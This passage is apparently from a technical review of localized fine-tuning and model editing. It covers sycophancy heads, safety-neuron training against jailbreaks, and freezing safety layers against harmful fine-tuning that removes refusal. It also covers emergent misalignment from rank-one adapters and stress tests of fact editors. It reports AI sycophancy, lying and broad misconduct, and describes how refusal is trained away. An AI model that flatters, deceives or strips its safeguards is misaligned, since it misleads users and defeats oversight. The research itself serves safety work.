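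O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried pinpoint tuning with 48 heads on two Gemma-2 models. Their own method trains a probe to recognize sycophancy from sparse autoencoder features, translates the probe's weights back into the model's coordinates, and trains only the roughly 3% with the largest weights. They call these neurons, but they are coordinates of the vectors that enter and leave the MLP, not its hidden units. The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one, with the 2-billion-parameter model first and the 9-billion-parameter one second.

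| Training | Questions on language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% / 98.6% | 50.2% / 74.2% | 90.4% / 98.7% |
| Invented opinions | 49.3% / 98.6% | 49.1% / 74.6% | 79.7% / 98.7% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.8% / 98.7% | 50.1% / 74.0% | 90.4% / 99.3% |
| Probe-selected coordinates | 50.0% / 83.4% | 79.6% / 86.1% | 50.2% / 60.8% |

Pinpoint tuning barely changed these scores, although it lowered all four of the larger model's scores on a separate flattery benchmark. The training data may have limited the effect here, because O'Brien and colleagues generated it with an older Llama model instead of the Gemma models they were training.

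The study's own method had mixed results. It made both models more sycophantic about politics. The smaller model scored 50.0% and 50.2%, about what random guessing between two answers would produce. That model may have stopped being influenced by the user's opinion, or it may have stopped distinguishing between the answers. The study had no test of general ability and no random control, so it doesn't show what the choice of coordinates contributed.

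### Sycophancy in the attention heads

Path patching may still find the right heads despite the weak results. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) patched the outputs of the four highest-ranked heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts on which the model was always sycophantic. This cut the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more heads added little. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) offers a possible reason. In Gemma-3, the heads whose activations best reveal sycophancy attend mostly to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees.

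But the heads that affect sycophancy also tend to affect lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked heads separately by their effect on sycophancy and on lying, using unrelated prompts, and the effects correlated at 0.49 to 0.93 across three models. Training sycophancy heads could therefore also change how a model lies, for better or worse.

Some forms of sycophancy may have no dedicated attention heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes three forms that mostly share one set of heads. The form with the most compact representation in the residual stream, and so the easiest to steer, had no dedicated head. A behaviour can be easy to read from a model's activations even though the computation behind it is spread out. In many newer models, several heads also share key and value matrices, so a developer cannot train those matrices for one head without affecting the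 others that use them.

### Training safety neurons

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around this with jailbreaks, such as prompts that disguise the request as role-play. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen refusal by training only safety neurons.

NeST trains a probe in each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by each MLP neuron's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. It keeps neurons whose probe weight is more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. It then groups neurons that respond to similar prompts, and all the neurons in a group share one trainable vector:

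$$W'_{:,i} = W_{:,i} + u_{c(i)}$$

Here $W_{:,i}$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, and $c(i)$ is its group. If a layer of width 4,096 has 300 safety neurons in three groups, NeST trains 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 parameters in that layer instead of 300 × 4,096, or about 1.2 million. NeST selects the neurons by probing, so the selection is not causal localization.

Behrouzi and colleagues trained ten text models on plainly worded harmful requests paired with refusals, and on ordinary questions paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on 1,000 jailbreaks, and two safety classifiers judged the responses. The table shows averages over the ten models.

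| Training | Parameters trained | Successful jailbreaks, first judge | Successful jailbreaks, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Full model | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| SN-Tune, another safety-neuron method | 116 million | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |

NeST nearly matched the full-model update while updating a tiny fraction of the parameters. Its lead over LoRA was 6.5 points according to the first judge but 0.5 according to the second. SN-Tune performed poorly, which shows that training safety neurons does not guarantee a good result.

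NeST lowered average accuracy from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The study does not report matching figures for the full-model run, so it is unclear whether restricting the update reduced these losses. The trained models refused only 0.9% of harmless questions, but this test was easy because the questions came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples.

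The ablations vary how many neurons NeST trains and how it groups them, but none trains a random set. Training more neurons generally helped, with 0.5% of jailbreaks succeeding under a looser threshold and 3.7% under a stricter one. Giving every neuron its own vector lowered the rate from 1.1% to 0.3% but took about 13 times as many parameters. This pattern would also be expected if the benefit came from trainable capacity rather than the particular neurons.

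Safety neurons are fairly reproducible, unlike many of the circuits in the trials on skills. NeST's selections overlapped by an average of 77% when the probe's random seed changed and 90% when the harmful prompts changed. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used a different method and found overlaps above 95% between models trained with different seeds. Behrouzi and colleagues also reused the neurons found in each original model to repair versions that others had fine-tuned for medicine, finance, languages and other purposes. The jailbreak success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. Reusing the neurons avoids repeating the search, but without a random control it is still unclear whether the search was necessary.

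### Freezing safety layers

The opposite strategy is to freeze the parts responsible for refusal while fine-tuning the rest of the model. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal, and a few dozen harmful examples can remove it. Earlier work identified a band of middle layers that distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones and proposed freezing those layers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on harmful training data.

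The researchers first fine-tuned six models until they stopped refusing. They then patched in the original model's activations, one layer at a time. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth, which suggested protecting the layers up to that point. They froze those layers and repeated the harmful training. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

When the training data included only a few harmful examples, freezing the located layers preserved more refusal than the control in all four models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal stayed between 74% and 92% when 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, compared with 92% to 96% in the original model. The model still learned its task. When 15% was harmful, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. With 100 harmful examples and no ordinary data, refusal was close to zero in all six models. Lee and colleagues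 conclude that freezing protects against accidental contamination but not against anyone who chooses how much harmful data to include.

They also froze the published bands of safety layers in four models. The refusal rate fell below 20% in every case, and freezing these bands preserved refusal no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. The original results came from training on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers, not on openly harmful examples, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

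After training with the located layers frozen, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal now came back at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15, because training had suppressed it in another way, using only the unfrozen layers. As with causal tracing of facts, the localization correctly described how the model worked at the time but did not identify a place that controls the behaviour. With the located layers frozen, a safety classifier still rated the responses of all six models as less harmful than after unrestricted training, partly because more responses included warnings without refusing outright. The control had almost no such effect, so the choice of layers mattered to some extent.

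Whole layers may be too coarse a unit to freeze. *NeuronTune* (2025) located 2,000 neurons important for safety and 2,000 important for usefulness in LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, and found both kinds in every layer. Freezing a layer therefore also freezes neurons that the new task may need. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead preserves the internal representations behind refusal during fine-tuning. It reports jailbreak rates comparable to the original model's and competitive performance on the new task.

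Another proposal is to repair refusal after fine-tuning by writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, 2026). Lee and colleagues tried a related repair in Llama-3.1-8B, but restoring that direction in the activations brought back little refusal. Their model had undergone deliberate harmful training, which may cause worse damage than the specialist training that the proposal addresses.

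### Emergent misalignment from a rank-one adapter

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that results from narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious responses to unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in other settings, including reinforcement learning.

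The size of the effect varies widely. A critic discussing *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by Turner and colleagues, points out that its replication with a Qwen-2.5 model produced misaligned answers only 6% of the time. Other training data has much stronger effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models trained on narrow datasets about medicine, finance and sports, respectively. On 168 prompts about other subjects, they gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time.

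Emergent misalignment does not require a large update. Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, and Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, explain what such an adapter does. In the LoRA formula, a rank-1 $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column, so the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + (Ax)\,B$$

The product $Ax$ is one number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of the same vector $B$ to the layer's output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers. Training such adapters on bad medical advice was enough to make models misbehave generally.

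An update with few parameters can still be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which follows the earlier set-up, uses a scaling constant $\alpha$ of 256 for its single rank-1 adapter and 64 for adapters of rank 32. With the usual factor of $\alpha/r$, the rank-1 product is multiplied by 256 and the rank-32 product by 2. Even a small update can have wide effects if it moves the model's activations along a direction that many later components use as input, just as a rank-1 intervention in the *ReFT* experiments could make a model reproduce a whole passage of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

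The rank-1 experiments show that restricting an update does not by itself prevent emergent misalignment. This weakens a common argument for localized updates. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, cite emergent misalignment as a danger of updating every neuron. The experiments did not test whether updating a component chosen by interpretability would have been safer, because they were designed to cause misalignment with as small an update as possible.

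A post on *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* suggests that restricting the update could even make misalignment worse, because a low-rank update favours simple solutions, and a general change of personality may be simpler than learning exactly when to write insecure code. This is a hypothesis, and low rank cannot be the whole explanation, because higher-rank adapters also produce emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes emergent misalignment to training's built-in bias towards some solutions over others.

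The same misconduct can also come from different changes, so a developer who blocks one route to it may leave others open. Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction by taking the difference between one model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned responses. According to their summary of *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, this direction could be used to reduce misconduct in models trained on other data and with larger adapters. Yet it was almost perpendicular to the direction learned by a single rank-1 adapter, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04, even though the two had similar effects later in the network. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports more agreement between the weight changes themselves, which had fairly high cosine similarities across different harmful datasets.

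### Changing the activations during training

Two methods from 2025 use interpretability to prevent unwanted changes without choosing which weights to train. Both intervene on activations only during fine-tuning.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted direction from the activations while the model trains. If $v$ is that direction, with length one, every activation $h$ becomes

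$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

With the invented values $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, $v^\top h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. If a training step moved $h$ further along $v$, $h'$ would stay the same, and so would the loss. Training therefore has to fit the data in some way other than strengthening the unwanted concept at that point.

According to *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, the method reduced emergent misalignment tenfold while preserving performance on the trained task. However, removing a direction can also interfere with other features that overlap with it under superposition, so testing only the trained task can miss some of the damage.

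Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction during training. It relies on persona vectors, which a different Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process starts from a plain-language description of a trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other. It then keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

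Steering a model towards a bad trait during training can prevent it from learning that trait. If the training data push the model towards the trait and steering already supplies it, the weights no longer need to change in that direction. Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift of 3 units along the vector (again an invented figure). Without steering, the weights learn all 3. If steering supplies 2, the weights need to learn only 1, which is all that remains when the steering stops. If steering supplies 5, the weights would have to learn −2, which would leave the model with less of the trait than it had originally. The strength of the steering therefore has to suit the data. This arithmetic is approximate because real models are only roughly linear along the vector.

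Both methods require the developer to name the unwanted trait, or find its direction, before training. The directions carry over between datasets, so a developer could extract one from a model that has developed the trait and use it to protect the next model. But developers training a model to write insecure code would have had no obvious reason to look for a direction for general malice until the first such model showed it.

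## Stress tests of edited models against properly trained fine-tuning

Changes to facts are easier to test than changes in conduct, because researchers can work out which other answers should change with a fact and which should stay the same. They have therefore tested edited models more rigorously than the original ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit papers did, by asking about the consequences of an edit, applying thousands of edits, and letting the model answer in its own words. The editing methods mostly do poorly in these tests. Fine-tuning a single layer or matrix has long been a weak baseline in this field, but it does much better when researchers train the model in the usual way.

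### The consequences of one changed fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines ripple effects as the further changes that an edit implies. One example edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, checks six kinds of related fact.

| Test | What should be true after the edit |
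|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling of Prince |
| Relation specificity | Prince still has the same mother |

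The Paisley Park question is especially difficult for ROME, which edits only the key for "Prince", because the question never mentions him. The edit can take effect only if the model identifies the label's founder before the edited layer and represents him at that layer much as it does when his name is in the prompt.

The first results, from 2023, were poor. Cohen and colleagues tested edited models on questions related to the edited facts, counting only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which tend to have more consequences. Among 200 of ROME's failures that the researchers inspected in LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in only about a fifth. In the rest, it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer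 or called the answer unknown. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by an average of 29 points in LLaMA.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on questions that depend on chains of two to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly before editing. After ROME's edits, it gave the right new answer to 7.4% of the questions, although for 84.6% it could recall each fact in the chain separately. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the full questions to 19.9%.

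The choice of which layer to edit matters much more for two-step questions than for the edited fact itself. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied ROME at different layers of GPT-J and asked two-step questions, some needing the edited fact in the first step and others in the second. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits.

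| Layers edited | Correct, edit needed for first step | Correct, edit needed for second step | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The model seems to work out the first step in early layers and the second in later ones, so an edit in a later layer misses the first step. But the same fact can be the first step of one question and the second step of another, so no single layer suits both, however accurately a developer locates the fact. Editing layer 5 alone gave an average accuracy of 16.1%, and copying the edit into six layers raised it to 31.6%. All of that gain came from questions where the edited fact was the second step. Copying the edit also severely damaged performance on similar subjects and made the model's generated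 text much more repetitive.

Newer editors improve on ROME, but they still don't reliably carry an edit through to its consequences. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits to popular facts. AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliases and on preservation, but 21% on logical generalization and 48% on the first compositionality test. On the second, the Paisley Park kind, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's new method all scored zero. Park and Jo warn against ranking methods by such scores, because RippleEdits counts only edits that pass an initial check. In their own tests, the number that passed varied from 18 to 99 out of 100.

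*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring every requested edit. The table shows their results for LLaMA3-8B after 839 edits. Their method, JNO, chooses the target values for an edit and its related facts together, and rejects edits that look risky (3.7% of requests).

| Editor | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Reasoning from the edit | Relation specificity |
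|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 72.4% |

These scores are inflated for all four methods because Huang and colleagues used logical rules to generate related facts for each edit, and every method installed those facts too. AlphaEdit's 43.2% therefore partly measures how well it stores supplied consequences, not how well the model derives them. The researchers also found that an edit disturbed other facts more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, as the editing equations predict.

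### Many edits to one model

An editing method that does little harm in one edit may do a lot over many. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied ROME to four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, one edit at a time. In GPT-J, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, facts about similar subjects, and skill at tasks such as detecting paraphrases. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, it suddenly lost almost all ability to recall earlier edits, perform the tasks or accept new facts.

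The sudden loss came from particular edits. When Gupta and colleagues applied each of these edits to a fresh model, it disabled the model immediately. These edits moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. MEMIT had no disabling edits, perhaps because it spreads each change over several layers. It lost roughly a third as many earlier facts as ROME, though it also broke down eventually. The slow phase instead occurs because each edit moves the layer a little further from the weights that the rest of the network was trained with. Freezing everything else cannot prevent this, and may even contribute to it, because the other layers never adapt.

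In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for single edits that ruin a model. With ROME they found 77 in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7B, well under 1% of the edits they tried. In the worst Llama2 case, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751 and accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 78% to 51%. Most of the harmful edits to the two GPT models concerned one-word subjects at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft".

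The standard tests can miss such a collapse. After one edit changed the maker of Apple's program Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity above 6,000 but still passed the check on an unrelated fact. Averages over thousands of edits also hide these cases. An inconsistency in how ROME's code computed keys, which R-ROME corrects, may explain many of them. In Llama2, uncorrected ROME was harmless on ordinary facts, with perplexity still at 37.5 after 107 successive edits, but the model collapsed when the series was made up of the hard cases.

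AlphaEdit and its successors withstand more edits. Huang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B and checked whether the model preferred each new answer to the old one. ROME scored 61.5% and MEMIT 62.6%, not far above the 50% that a broken model would get by chance. AlphaEdit scored 97.8%, SUIT 98.8% and JNO 97.9%. On similar subjects, AlphaEdit scored 65.6%, SUIT 73.9% and JNO 76.6%. These newer methods seem to solve the problem for at least the first few thousand edits, but the test only requires the model to prefer one of two answers, which is much easier than producing the right one.

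### Letting the model answer in its own words

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the reported success of model editing depends on the test. The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and edited each model to correct the answers it had got wrong. For example, when asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the edited model should answer "Horacio Coppola".

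Editing studies commonly check such an answer by teacher forcing. The test program supplies "Horacio" and checks whether the model continues with "Coppola", even if the model would have started with another name. The program also ignores anything beyond the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches. The model doesn't get this help when a user asks it a question. The table shows how LLaMA3-8B's scores on 3,000 QAEdit questions fell as the researchers removed the help. FT-M is a simple baseline that fine-tunes one layer's MLP on the whole answer.

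| Evaluation, with each change added to those above | ROME (corrected) | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Prompt includes instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

In every column, the last change did the most harm. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. A model that does this has stored the fact but is still not much use to someone asking the question. Part of the problem is easy to fix, because the usual training targets don't mark where an answer ends.

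Six methods averaged 38.5% success on QAEdit in Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual test. That average includes GRACE, which scored 1.2%, and two other weak methods. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The choice of questions mattered less than how answers were scored, since success on the older ZsRE and CounterFact questions also fell to about half.

Changing the sentence format can have a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues edited facts using ZsRE questions, then tested the same facts with sentences to complete. For about 70% of the successful edits, the model did not complete the sentence with the new answer. One edited GPT-2 XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth when asked directly, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

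*The Mirage of Model Editing* then tested models after 1,000 successive QAEdit edits, letting them answer freely. ROME and MEMIT retained at most 0.2% of the edits in any of the three models. FT-M, the simple baseline, retained 23% to 53%, overtaking both. But it preserved the answers to only 0.4% to 20% of unrelated questions, which would make the models useless in practice.

### Training edits one at a time or together

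Several of the same researchers then investigated why fine-tuning did so much damage. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues trace much of the damage to the order of training. Editing studies usually train depth-first, repeating one edit until the model has memorized it, then moving to the next and never returning. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, making several passes through the whole dataset and changing the weights a little for each example.

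Yang and colleagues changed only the order of the updates. They trained the same weights and still updated after each example. They tested FT-M on 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA3-8B, letting the model answer freely. Reliability rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and success on paraphrases rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. In Mistral-7B, reliability rose from 41.1% to 100%.

At the end of the depth-first run, the model recalled 51% of the first fifth of the edits and 96% of the last fifth, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After the breadth-first run, it recalled 97% to 99% of every fifth.

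This casts doubt on earlier comparisons in which specialized editors beat fine-tuning over a long series of edits, because the fine-tuned weights were capable of holding the facts. It doesn't affect comparisons on single edits, such as the original ROME experiments, because the two training orders are identical when there is only one edit. Changing the order also didn't help FT-L, a common version of fine-tuning that trains only on the last token of an answer, which scored close to zero either way.

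Breadth-first training alone did not eliminate the side effects of editing. Yang and colleagues measured general capability as the average score on tests of broad knowledge, factual questions, sentiment, translation and school mathematics. LLaMA3-8B scored 57.3% before editing, 28.3% after depth-first FT-M and 39.3% after breadth-first FT-M. In Mistral-7B, switching from depth-first to breadth-first training slightly lowered the score.

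Larger batches helped more, substantially improving FT-M's general capability while slightly worsening its performance on paraphrases. With a batch size of one, each update follows the gradient from a single fact, which can be erratic. Averaging the gradients over many facts cancels some of the movement specific to any one fact. Neither repair required knowing where the model stores facts.

### A search over 160 locations

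FT-M had taken its choice of which weights to train from editors such as ROME. Yang and colleagues tested the alternatives by fine-tuning one location at a time on 1,000 ZsRE edits. They tried five locations in each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, 160 in total: the entire layer, its attention, its MLP, the up-projection and the down-projection. They repeated the search on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The search is the best direct evidence so far on how much the location of a fact edit matters.

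Edit reliability was close to perfect at almost every location, and most stable in the down-projections. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works at most layers, and extends it to a thousand edits and a different way of computing the edits.

General capability and success on paraphrases depended much more on location. Success on paraphrases peaked around layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers, and rose to a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Capability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher. Tuning larger units, such as an entire MLP, generalized better to paraphrases, while tuning single projection matrices preserved capability better. A developer therefore has to choose which to favor, and Yang and colleagues favored capability.

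| Model | Layers | Location chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 32 | Down-projection in layer 22 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | All of layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Down-projection in layer 6 |

They found these locations by trial rather than causal analysis. In two of the three models, the chosen location is far above the early and middle layers that tracing usually favours. But they did not compare tracing effects with the damage at each location, so some form of causal localization might still have predicted the choice, which anyone could now check using the published results.

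A rough rule of tuning the down-projections in later layers may replace the search. These worked well in all three models, although an early layer was slightly better in Qwen. Yang and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a different architecture, and to 1,000 QAEdit questions, without searching again. Reliability was 96.3% and general capability fell only from 47.1% to 45.6%, but success on paraphrases was just 40.7%.

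### Against specialized editors

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, larger batches and one chosen location. Yang and colleagues compared it with six editors on 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. They added an end marker to every method's training targets and let the models answer freely. The table shows the ZsRE results, with reliability first and general capability second.

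| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – / 57.3% | – / 44.8% | – / 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% / 25.7% | 24.3% / 18.1% | 39.6% / 47.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% / 54.7% | 3.3% / 15.1% | 2.7% / 16.3% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% / 57.4% | 26.1% / 21.3% | 54.6% / 60.7% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% / 55.9% | 40.4% / 44.2% | 40.1% / 59.3% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% / 57.0% | 98.9% / 42.7% | 98.9% / 59.1% |

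LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the next best method by an average of 33.7 points. AlphaEdit preserved LLaMA3 fairly well but ruined the other two models. Its settings may not have suited them, since Huang and colleagues got good results from AlphaEdit on a smaller Qwen2.5 model, though with an easier test.

The comparison provides little evidence about interpretability, because the editing methods also make localized updates. LocFT-BF also has an advantage over them because it trains on every edit again in each pass. Yang and colleagues propose adding each new fact to the accumulated edits and retraining on all of them. At their reported speed of 0.27 seconds per edit, 3,000 edits take about 14 minutes, so it would be easy to retrain once a day but wasteful to do so for every new fact.

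LocFT-BF did less well on CounterFact paraphrases, which put irrelevant text before the original prompt. In LLaMA3, it answered 33.2% of them correctly, compared with 39.9% for AlphaEdit and 48.5% for MEMIT, which both train with random text in front of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues trained LocFT-BF with the same kind of text, its LLaMA3 score rose to 50.9%, with almost no change in capability. In Qwen, its score rose from 11.8% to 44.9%.

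These paraphrases are the only test of how far LocFT-BF's edits generalize. Yang and colleagues did not test ripple effects or multi-step questions, and they replaced the usual check on facts about similar subjects with the tests of general capability. A model could keep its mathematics and translation skills while confusing the facts most closely related to each edit.

### One location against the full model

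Yang and colleagues also trained every weight on the same edits, using the same software as for the restricted update. On ZsRE, restricting the update had both benefits and drawbacks.

| Model | Paraphrases, full model | Paraphrases, one location | Change in capability, full model | Change in capability, one location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 87.6% | 79.1% | −16.8 points | −1.2 points |
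| Mistral-7B | 87.4% | 71.4% | −28.8 points | −3.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7% | 75.7% | +0.5 points | +2.3 points |

Reliability was at least 95% in all six runs. Full-model training generalized better to paraphrases in every model, and also on the other two datasets. It seriously damaged LLaMA3 and Mistral, which Yang and colleagues take as proof that it is too destructive for editing. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen, whose general capability was not harmed on ZsRE, was hardly harmed on the newer WikiBigEdit dataset, and was lowered by 5 points on CounterFact.

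Restricting the update clearly helped two of the three models, although a lower learning rate or some general text in the training data might have reduced the damage from full training. Full training also taught the facts more thoroughly, so some of its extra damage may be a side effect of better generalization.

### A hundred thousand edits

Yang and colleagues increased the number of ZsRE edits to 100,000, using LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared LocFT-BF with RLEdit and UltraEdit, which had preserved both models' general capability at 3,000 edits but sharply reduced it beyond 20,000. LocFT-BF kept near-perfect reliability and preserved general capability throughout, although its success on paraphrases declined.

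Larger models did not need a new search for where to edit. For Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the researchers either reused layer 6 or chose the layer at the same relative depth, and reliability on 1,000 edits stayed between 98.6% and 99.5%. After all 100,000 edits, the 72-billion-parameter model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions, so one location can evidently hold a very large number of edits. However, it gave the new answer to only 57.6% of the paraphrases, and its general capability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.
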